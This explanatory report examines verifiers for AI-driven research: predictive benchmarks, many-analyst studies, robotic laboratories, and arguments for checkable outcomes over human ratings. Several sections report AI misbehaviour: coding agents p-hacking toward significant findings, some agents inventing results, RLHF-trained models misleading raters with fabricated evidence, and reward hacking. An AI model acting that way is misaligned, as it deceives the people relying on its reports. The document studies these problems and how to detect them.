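| Fuzzing | Crashes, hangs and memory errors | Milliseconds per input, hours or days in total | Processor time | Accepts wrong answers that cause no crash |
| Run time | Speed on a particular machine | Seconds to hours | Repeated measurements | Favours lucky timings |
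| Training loss | How well a trained model predicts data | Minutes to weeks | Specialised processors | Favours changes that help only small models |
| Score of a mathematical construction | Size or other exact properties | Often under a second | Searching for the object | Accepts invalid objects if it checks only sample points or rounds its numbers |
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Whether a proof establishes a formal statement | Seconds to hours | Translating the mathematics | Accepts a correct proof of a statement that nobody intended |

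## Data analysis and laboratory experiments as verifiers

Outside software and mathematics, checking research usually requires data about the world. This data may already exist, or a laboratory may have to produce it.

The term data analysis covers both prediction and drawing conclusions from data. Only prediction comes with a ready-made verifier, because a developer can measure a program's error on held-out data. When the analyst has to conclude, for instance, whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, no part of the dataset contains the answer, so the developer has no correct answer to hold out and check the program against.

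### Predicting hidden data

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA works on *scorable tasks*, which are problems where a program can rate any solution with a number. As in AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores.

ERA keeps every program in a tree, where each one is attached to the program it came from. To decide which program to rewrite next, ERA picks the one with the highest value of

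rank + c × √N / (n × (1 + v))

Here rank is the program's position among all programs so far, n is the number of programs, v counts the program and all its descendants, and N is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. The constant c sets how much the search explores, and Aygün and colleagues found that c = 1 works well. Suppose the tree holds 100 programs and N is 400. A new program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.10, while one with 18 descendants gets 0.01. If ranks run from 0 for the worst program to 1 for the best, the difference equals about nine places in the ranking. ERA can therefore return to a program it has explored little when the one it has been building on stops improving. Scores typically levelled off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

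One of the tasks came from genetics. Laboratories can measure which genes are active in individual cells, but datasets from different laboratories also contain technical differences, known as batch effects. A good method removes these effects and keeps the real biological differences. ERA optimised its programs on one dataset, and Aygün and colleagues then scored the best ones on six others, with 1.7 million cells in total, from a public benchmark. Of 87 methods that ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on the benchmark's leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the leading published method. It combined two existing techniques, and by editing the code, the researchers confirmed that the combination mattered.

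Another task was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. Dozens of expert teams submit weekly forecasts to a hub run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which combines them into an ensemble forecast. The error score penalises inaccurate forecasts and stated ranges that are too wide or too narrow. For each period of the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a model by its score on the previous six weeks and used it to forecast the weeks that followed. ERA's average error was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble.

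This comparison is less secure than the genetic one. Aygün and colleagues ran it retrospectively, with data as it stood on 1 May 2025, whereas the other teams had to forecast each week in real time, possibly from figures that hospitals later corrected. The paper also reports that 14 strategies beat the ensemble on a shorter test with three forecast dates. Each strategy made 624 forecasts across four time horizons and 52 places, but one unexpected turn in the epidemic would affect most of them at once. ERA's hybrid strategies alone numbered 26, so a few strategies could have beaten the ensemble by luck.

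A held-out score measures how well a program predicts, but a program can predict hospital admissions well without representing why people fall ill. Aygün and colleagues distinguish optimising predictive models from scientific discovery, which requires reasoning about causes and theories.

### Same data, different conclusions

When an agent tests a hypothesis on a dataset, running its code can show that the code executes and that it produced the numbers in the agent's report, but not that the analysis was the right one for the question.

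Suppose a survey covers two countries in two different years. In the first country, the share of immigrants rises from 5% to 10% and support for welfare rises from 70% to 72%. In the second, the share rises from 20% to 25% and support rises from 60% to 62%. Fitting one line through all four points gives a fall in support of 0.56 points for each additional point of immigration. Comparing each country only with itself gives a rise of 0.4 points. Both analyses run without error. Which result to believe depends on whether the countries differ in other ways that affect support, and correct calculations on these numbers would not settle that. Real datasets add further choices, such as which respondents to exclude and which background variables (covariates) to adjust for.

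Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave 73 teams of social scientists the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Every participant who finished became a coauthor regardless of what their team found, which removed the usual incentive to find something striking.

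The teams with numerical results submitted 1,253 statistical models. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23, and concluded in 12 that it could not be tested with the data. The organisers also reran each team's code and found coding mistakes. Some teams changed their results, but the wide spread remained after the corrections.

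Breznau and colleagues then looked for the causes of the spread. They identified 107 decisions that at least three teams had made, such as the choice of estimator or the treatment of particular countries. The main decisions explained only 2.6% of the variation in the numerical results. A reviewer with a checklist of the usual choices would therefore have been unlikely to predict a team's answer.

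Immigration and welfare may be an unusually difficult case. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports a project that took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts reanalyse it. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 2% reached the opposite one, and 24% found no effect or were inconclusive. Only 34% came within a narrow margin of the original effect size. A second analysis is a useful check on the direction of a typical published finding, but a weaker check on its size.

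### How accurate are an agent's conclusions?

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, does this kind of open-ended work. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it runs many agents for up to 12 hours to analyse the data and read the literature. A shared record of their findings determines the next tasks. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either code or a publication.

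To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. Expert scientists marked each statement as supported or refuted after doing their own analysis or literature search. The experts could not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. Overall, they supported 79.4% of the statements, but the share varied by type:

| Type of statement | Share the experts supported | Count implied by the percentage |
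|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis of data and literature | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |

The figure for synthesis is the least certain because it rests on only 19 statements, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. Hiding the code kept the experts from simply following Kosmos's choices, but some disagreements may therefore reflect the experts' own choices rather than an error by Kosmos. Because the check relies on human judgement informed by fresh analysis, it is too slow and expensive for a developer to run thousands of times during training.

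One Kosmos run shows why interpretation is harder to get right than calculation. Researchers had cooled the brains of mice, which protects against injury, and measured the chemicals in them. For the 15 chemicals that changed most, Kosmos's estimates were almost identical to the researchers'. Kosmos then concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not establish this. The researchers had measured how much of each chemical was present at one moment, but the conclusion was about how fast cells produce them.

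### Agents that choose a favourable analysis

An agent that runs many analyses can also choose which one to report. When human researchers try analyses until one is statistically significant, critics call it *p-hacking*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, a value of 0.05 or less counts as significant, so when there is no real effect, an analysis chosen in advance gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

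Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Running 15 independent tests and reporting the best would produce a significant result 54% of the time, and running 41 would produce one 88% of the time.

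The agents in that experiment were invited to look for something striking. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, used a gentler prompt. They told each agent to analyse the data rigorously, but also gave it a short paragraph stating a prior belief, for example that immigration strengthens or weakens support for welfare. Each agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then selected one of the 100 for its report. One analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

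On the immigration data, the average gap between the conclusions of agents with opposite beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human teams with opposite views. The agents' estimates were nearly the same in the first round but drifted apart as the agents chose what to try next, and the final selection widened the gap further. In one case, two agents found almost the same negative relationship. The agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself, as in the two-country example above. A smaller gap appeared even when the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

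Review did not expose the problem. Another AI model read a summary of each of the 160 analyses and found no major error in 137 (86%). Statisticians with doctoral-level training reviewed 40 of the analyses, and at least two of the three reviewers approved 31. The reviewers often disagreed, so their approval is not strong evidence that an analysis was sound. Still, the pass rates were similar for both beliefs, which suggests that a reader could not have identified the slanted reports by their quality.

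Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found a weaker effect of belief alone. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three datasets and fixed in advance the quantity that the agents had to estimate. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. Encouraging the agents to search for support raised the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis by 34 to 66 percentage points compared with the sceptical description. The agents of Miao and colleagues had to fit 100 models before they chose, which may have given their beliefs more opportunity to affect the result.

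Bertran and colleagues also used an AI auditor, which read the complete record of each run instead of a summary. In early trials, some agents had invented their results and others had recalled a published answer without analysing the data, and a complete record can reveal both. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to p-hack and 23% of those with neutral instructions. The analyses that passed the audit still reached different conclusions.

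*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) suggests that part of the explanation may be *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to adjust their answers to a user's stated views. The usual protection against human p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before they see any results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this works poorly when the analysis relies on a language model, because a researcher can run the analysis privately, revise it, and only then register the plan. The remedy in the paper's title is to register the plan for a model that does not exist yet.

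Agents do have one advantage over human analysts, which is that a researcher can reset them and run them again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and record when it chooses the same analysis again. From these runs they estimate a multiplier:

λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given a p-value at least as small as the reported one) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

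If the agent's choice of analysis does not depend on the results, λ is 1. By Bayes' rule, among the cases where the agent chose the analysis, the probability of a p-value this small is λ × p, so λ × p replaces the reported p-value. In a test on the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. With λ at 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 would become 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false alarm rate close to 5%.

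The correction requires many more runs and assumes that the instructions stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a researcher who reads the result, rewrites the prompt and tries again. It also doesn't show whether the chosen analysis was appropriate. In the two-country example, an agent that always fitted a single line through the four points would have a multiplier of 1, but its answer could still be wrong.

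Miao and colleagues propose comparing a reported result with those of many other reasonable analyses, which agents can now produce cheaply. Their *m-value* is the share of these analyses that would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human teams' analyses, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value is a reason to be suspicious of a result, but a high one offers little reassurance if most analysts make the same mistake.

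### One round in a robotic laboratory

A new experiment can produce evidence that no existing dataset contains. In a *self-driving laboratory*, an AI system proposes experiments, robots carry them out, and the system uses the measurements to propose the next experiments. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built such a loop around GPT-5. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how it worked in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

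Smith and colleagues wanted to make protein more cheaply without living cells. The method, cell-free protein synthesis, mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA and a few dozen possible ingredients such as salts, amino acids and sources of energy. They used a protein that glows green, because its brightness shows how much the mixture has made.

GPT-5 began each round by designing plates with 384 wells. A plate held 78 mixtures, each in four wells, along with controls. A program then checked whether the laboratory could carry out the design, for example whether each ingredient was in stock and the volumes were allowed. Robots dispensed the ingredients into reactions of 20 microlitres, less than half a drop, and usually kept them at 30°C for 20 hours. An instrument measured the brightness of each well, and software calculated the amount of protein by comparing the brightness with that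 of samples of known concentration. GPT-5 received the amounts, interpreted them in a notebook entry, and designed the next plates.

The program that checked the designs missed faults in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 had overfilled the wells, and Smith and colleagues then added a rule against overfilling. In the other, a unit conversion error left only two sugars in each well, so no protein formed.

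Six rounds took six months and covered 29,527 mixtures. The best mixture produced protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The team that set the previous record published the $698 figure, so differences between the two laboratories may account for part of the gain.

Based on the published figures, a litre of the new mixture costs about $1,280, compared with $1,676 for the old one, and roughly four-fifths of the saving comes from using less bacterial extract and DNA. The laboratory's protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 did not discover that part of the saving, but it did find combinations of the other ingredients that still gave a high yield with the smaller amounts.

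People also improved the process between rounds. After the third round, Ginkgo's staff changed the DNA and the preparation of the extract. OpenAI and Ginkgo then gave GPT-5 internet access, tools for data analysis and the paper describing the previous record. Performance rose sharply in the following round, but all these changes preceded that same round, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

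In the first three rounds, another language model scored the proposed designs in the role of a senior scientist, and the laboratory used the scores to choose which ones to run. Some of the best mixtures came from high-scoring designs and others from low-scoring ones, and costs continued to fall in the two rounds without scoring. Smith and colleagues could not establish that the scores were useful. Much else changed between rounds, so this is only weak evidence about the value of the model's opinions, but it suggests that the measurements contained information the scores did not.

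Some of GPT-5's notebook entries were open-ended data analysis of the kind discussed above. For example, in the last round, mixtures with spermidine, a cheap additive, produced about twice as much protein as mixtures without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures received spermidine, and those mixtures may have been better in other ways. A fair test would compare copies of the same mixture with and without spermidine. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible and say they need further experiments.

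OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists as a limitation that the result concerns one protein and one production system. Smith and colleagues tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, and only six reached a level visible in a standard test. Doing well on the green protein is therefore a proxy for the broader goal of producing proteins cheaply.

### Delay, cost and noise

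A unit test takes about 300 milliseconds, while a protein reaction takes 20 hours, about 240,000 times as long. The robots made up for part of this by testing many mixtures at once. Over six months they averaged about 160 new mixtures a day, while a single processor could run 288,000 unit tests a day. However, running more wells in parallel does not shorten a round. GPT-5 could revise its ideas in light of new results only five times in six months, whereas a coding agent may do so several times a minute.

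| Check | Delay | Cost per check | What makes the result uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | About 0.3 seconds | A tiny fraction of a cent | Very little, if the program always behaves the same way |
| Prediction of hidden data | The time to train and run the program | Processor time | Few independent datasets or time periods |
| Reanalysis by an agent | About 15 minutes | About $1.68 | Another reasonable analysis may give another answer |
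| Protein experiment | 20 hours or more | About 10 cents of ingredients for four wells, plus plates, robots and staff | Identical mixtures give different amounts of protein |

A program that passes a unit test will normally pass it again, but repeated laboratory measurements can differ widely. In the first protein experiments, the yields of identical mixtures on the same plate varied by more than 40% of their average. GPT-5 recorded this problem in its notebook, and Ginkgo's staff adjusted several ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately. The typical variation then fell to 17%. Averaging four wells halves it to 8.5%, but a comparison of two mixtures includes the error of both, so its error is 12%. A measured difference of 10% could therefore easily be due to chance. As with program timings, the best of thousands of measurements are partly due to luck, so Smith and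 colleagues retested the leading mixtures.

They repeated the tests in larger wells and in small tubes, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. The mixture with the lowest cost produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells. Another produced 2.77 grams in tubes and 0.78 in the small wells. Ranking the two mixtures by the robots' measurements would have put them in the wrong order for anyone who planned to use tubes. Repeating a measurement reduces random noise but does not correct for differences between the test conditions and those of the intended use.

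### The A-Lab dispute

In the protein experiments, brightness measures the product fairly directly, but readings from other instruments take more work to interpret. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic compounds by mixing and heating powders, then identifies the product by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at angles that depend on the spacing of their atoms, which produces a pattern of peaks. Software compares this pattern with those expected for various compounds to estimate which of them the sample contains.

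Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023) presented the first results from A-Lab in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. According to Chemistry World's summary, A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and, by its own analysis, made 41 of its 58 target compounds. The researchers described these compounds as new.

A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the results and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They accepted that the robots had made something and that the instrument had recorded the peaks, but disputed how the peaks had been interpreted. Different compounds can produce very similar patterns. For example, two metals may occupy separate positions in a crystal or share the same positions at random, and X-ray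 patterns often distinguish these cases poorly. Software that models only the ordered arrangement may report a new compound when the sample contains a known, disordered one.

Gerbrand Ceder, a leader of A-Lab, defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat, he also conceded that a person could interpret the X-ray patterns better than the automated analysis had.

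In *Author Correction*, which *Nature* eventually published, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they analysed the patterns again by hand, confirming 36 of 40 claimed successes and finding the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. Independent reviewers assessed this work. The team removed one more compound because it had been in the system's training data by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the corrected title says "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

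The correction supports A-Lab's ability to make its target compounds, with 36 successes out of 57 if the removed compound no longer counts. It drops the broader claim that the compounds were new. X-ray diffraction could not have established novelty, which requires a search of what chemists have already made. A wrong identification would do more damage in a closed loop than in a published paper that critics can examine, because the system would record a failed synthesis as a success, stop looking for a better recipe, and use the false result to plan its next experiments.

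## The case for checkable outcomes over human ratings

Verifiers can be slow, expensive or wrong, as the protein experiments and the A-Lab dispute showed. Researchers who favour them argue that human ratings are worse. Their case is based partly on how much an AI system can learn from each kind of feedback, and partly on how often expert opinion turns out to be wrong.

### Verifier's law

A well-known statement of this view is the AI researcher Jason Wei's blog post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, which starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid quickly. For other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, checking takes about as long as doing. Checking can also be harder, as when someone proposes a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment and it takes years to find out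 whether it benefits a population. Developers can make checking easier by writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He divides verifiability into five properties, and the table applies them to two verifiers described earlier.

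| Property | Meaning | Unit tests for fib | Protein experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the task fixes the value of fib(0) | Mostly: more protein for less money |
| Speed | A check takes a few seconds | About 0.3 seconds | 20 hours or more |
| Scale | Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes, 78 mixtures per plate |
| Low noise | The result follows the quality of the solution closely | Repeatable, but errors on untested inputs go unnoticed | Identical mixtures typically vary by 17% |
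| Graded reward | The results rank many solutions to one problem | Only with partial credit | Yes |

Wei asserts and illustrates this law but doesn't test it. He offers no scale for verifiability, so we can't take "proportional" literally. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few records of progress on tasks that are hard to verify, so we can't tell from the history of benchmarks whether progress on those tasks was slower.

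Wei's other main example is AlphaEvolve. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years, and the Hadamard matrices found in 2026 fit that prediction. But a problem that stays unsolved would hardly count against it, because that problem might not be solvable.

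Wei explains the law by saying that a neural network learns most when it can take many training steps and each step carries a lot of information. Wei concedes most benchmarks lack the fifth property and suggests averaging pass/fail results over many problems to get a graded score. This average can rank models, but a generator trained with GRPO still learns nothing from a problem on which all its attempts score 0.

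### Learning from consequences

David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it. For example, an expert could score a cake recipe after reading it, or someone could bake the cake and ask the person who eats it. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of feedback a *grounded reward* because it measures what the proposal led to.

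Someone who rates a cake after eating it is still giving an opinion, so a grounded reward need not come from a verifier. Silver and Sutton care about whether the feedback comes before or after the consequences. Much of the evidence against human ratings concerns ratings that people gave before seeing the consequences.

Their main argument is that prejudgement by experts limits how well a system can perform. If experts set the reward, training penalizes any strategy the experts fail to appreciate, even if it would have worked. They suggest that a system trained 300 years ago to match expert answers might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and that only experiments could have taken it further. They point to AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go and found strategies that changed how people play. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more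 by working with a proof checker.

These systems show that AI can go beyond its human examples when the rules of a game or of logic supply the reward. In those domains, however, winning the game or proving a theorem is itself the goal. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this type did not move from closed problems to open-ended ones.

The ceiling may also be higher than the argument implies, because people can recognise good work that they could not have produced. In Wei's own example, any layperson can tell whether a website works, although building one like Instagram takes a team of engineers years. So the argument depends on how well experts can recognise a good research idea before anyone has tried it.

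### How many opinions is an experiment worth?

Suppose a rater who compares two research ideas picks the better one 60% of the time. A developer can improve on this by asking more raters and taking the majority view. If n raters judge independently and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with a probability of about

Φ((p − 0.5) × √n / √(p(1 − p)))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Five raters at 60% reach 68%, and 25 reach 85%. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, the expression in brackets must equal 1.645, which gives n = 65. The first rater therefore needs 64 equally good and independent colleagues.

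Raters who have read the same papers probably don't make independent errors. Suppose that in 20% of pairs the worse idea has an attractive feature that misleads every rater, and that each rater is right 75% of the time on the remaining pairs. Each rater is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.75), but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, however many raters there are. If all raters always made the same mistakes, 65 of them would be no more accurate than one.

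Now suppose the developer runs the experiment. One idea's true average score on a benchmark is one point higher than the other's, and repeated runs of the same idea vary with a standard deviation of one point. A single run of each picks the better idea 76% of the time. With n runs of each, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2/n), so six runs of each raise the probability to 96%. Statistical significance is a stricter requirement, and an 80% chance of reaching it would take about 17 runs of each.

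The experiment looks better here partly because the example assumes a large improvement. If the idea added only 0.36 points, one run of each would pick the better idea 60% of the time, as often as the rater, and the developer would need about 42 runs of each to reach 95%. Experiments still have an advantage when the improvement is small, because repeated runs with different random seeds vary independently, so more runs average out the noise.

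### Expert scores before and after an experiment

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, examined what happens to a research idea's expert scores after someone carries it out. In an earlier study, they had collected language-model research ideas from human experts and from an AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and other experts had scored the ideas without knowing their source.

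For the new study, 43 researchers each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen. People had written 19 of the ideas, and the AI agent had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and could adjust details such as the dataset, but not the method. They then wrote short papers about the results. A new group of 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

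| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores fell significantly more after people ran the experiments, and the lead disappeared on every measure. A developer who had used the initial scores as a reward would have reinforced an advantage that did not hold up in the experiments.

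The reviewers' comments help explain the change. Those who saw only the idea often assumed that the method would work, and some said so. Those who saw the results looked at performance, weak comparisons and how much computing the methods needed, which the first group had largely overlooked. Six of the AI ideas originally included evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

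The human ideas scored higher after the experiments, but when Si and colleagues counted each idea once, the difference was not significant on any measure, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. The study supports Silver and Sutton's preference for judging after the consequences are known, but it compares one set of human ratings with another rather than with a verifier's results.

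All the ideas concerned ways of prompting language models. The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and newer models may produce ideas that hold up better. The finding about reviewers depends less on the model. In most cases, scores from before the experiment correlated only weakly with scores from after it. Poor foresight may not be the only reason, since random disagreement between reviewers would also weaken the correlation.

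### Predicting which idea will work

A companion study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), compared expert opinion with measured results. It used pairs of methods that a published paper had compared on at least three benchmarks. The method that did better on more of them counted as the winner. For each of 45 pairs in language research, five experts with relevant experience read descriptions of both methods, without the results, and predicted the winner.

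The majority was right about 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as random guessing. Using only the best expert on each topic raised accuracy to 60%, but the researchers identified those experts from the same 45 pairs, so 60% is probably too high.

The experts' answers also suggest a shared bias. On average, an expert agreed with the panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with 69% expected if five people tossed coins. The experts therefore agreed more often than chance, but they were not right more often than chance. Something in the descriptions seems to have misled several of them at once. It may have been impressive mathematics, since people often favoured the more mathematically complex idea in pairs where it had lost.

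With only 45 pairs, the panels' true accuracy could be between about 35% and 63%. Wen, Si and colleagues also call these pairs a challenging subset, so experts might do better on typical ones.

The same study trained a language model to make the predictions. Before this training, GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time on 1,585 pairs that each included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. After training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons, and with a tool that searched older papers, it was right 77% of the time. On the experts' 45 pairs it scored 64.4%. This is direct evidence that outcomes are a useful training signal, because the model improved by learning from recorded results rather than from anyone's opinion of the ideas.

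The researchers then tried the system on 33 unpublished comparisons from Si and colleagues' project. It got 21 right, which is encouraging but could still be luck. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach by using 11,488 pairs from 724 public leaderboards to train smaller models of 8 billion parameters.

Opinions are still much faster to get than outcomes. An expert needed about nine minutes to make a prediction, while Si and colleagues' participants took 103 hours to carry out one idea, enough time for nearly 700 predictions. Even a weak predictor that beats chance could help decide which ideas to test first. Wen, Si and colleagues suggest using theirs as a reward model for training idea generators, but a generator could then learn to produce ideas that the predictor scores highly instead of ideas that work.

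### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on human approval, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They used two tasks where they could establish the right answer independently. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve APPS problems.

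For the reading task, the researchers trained the model against a reward model trained on human judgements, once with judgements of the same task and once with general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the 10 programming students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

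| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of the same task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. On the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs but still made more mistakes.

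The programming result is weaker evidence against human ratings than it first appears. Wen, Zhong and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest APPS tests for its problem. They chose two simple tests because people in a pilot study had typically written two or three. This reward matched human judgements almost as well as people matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). But it is also a poor verifier, because it checks programs automatically with very few tests, so the result is evidence against small, simple test suites as much as against hurried raters.

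The researchers also trained the same starting models on actual correctness, using the answer key for the reading task and all the APPS tests, about 34 per problem, for programming. Correctness improved, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose much less. The comparison is between a good verifier and a bad one for programming, and between an answer key and a model of people's judgements for reading. But the answer key came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit, so a verifier can be built from careful, recorded human judgements.

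### Why developers turned to rule-based rewards

A reward model is trained to predict human ratings, so it adds its own errors to the raters' errors. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters because collecting enough human labels would have been expensive. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

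When they picked the best of n answers, the large model's score followed the formula

score = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the generator's usual output (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score is highest at d = α/(2β). Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as invented values. Picking the best of about 150 answers then gives the highest possible score, 1.0, while picking the best of 22,000 gives only 0.75. Searching harder makes the chosen answer worse, because it increasingly finds answers that the smaller model overrates. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

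When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it gave a related reason for using verifiers instead of neural reward models for mathematics and code. It said that such models were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and that retraining them would have required more computing and complicated the process. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise describes RLVR as an attempt to prevent this kind of hacking.

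Reward hacking and the use of reward models both continued after the switch. R1's developers used reward models in a later stage of training to make R1 more helpful. Verifiers can also contain a model. One example in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* is a model that checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), a different work from Lambert's textbook, describes human feedback and verifier rewards as complementary. Human feedback is noisy and differs between people. A verifier's reward is usually less noisy, but successes may be rare, and the reward tends to capture only a narrow part of quality. Some training runs now combine the two. In some of the runs in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a verifier scores the mathematics prompts and a reward model scores the chat prompts, with the reward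 model's scores divided by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale.

### Training the same model both ways

The most direct test of the case would be to train the same base model twice and change only the reward. *Where and What to Reward?* does this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, using the same algorithm and 5,000 mathematics prompts. One run uses a rule-based verifier, and another uses a reward model that never sees the correct answer. But mathematics benchmarks grade final answers against a key, so training with the verifier optimizes exactly what they measure. Even if the verifier-trained model scored clearly higher, that would be weak evidence about research tasks that have no key.

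Several studies of code generation compare two training signals that both come from test results, so they don't compare checkable outcomes with human ratings. *ACECODER* (2025) trained models on the results of automatically generated tests and, separately, on scores from a reward model that had learned from how many tests different programs passed. Both rewards improved performance, and the reward model raised one score on a set of basic Python problems by 3.2 points.

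In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) paired programs that passed their tests with programs that failed, and trained models to favour the ones that passed. One model's HumanEval score rose from 82.9% to 87.8%, whereas training it only on passing programs lowered the score to 79.3%. Training on comparisons can therefore be useful even when no person makes them.

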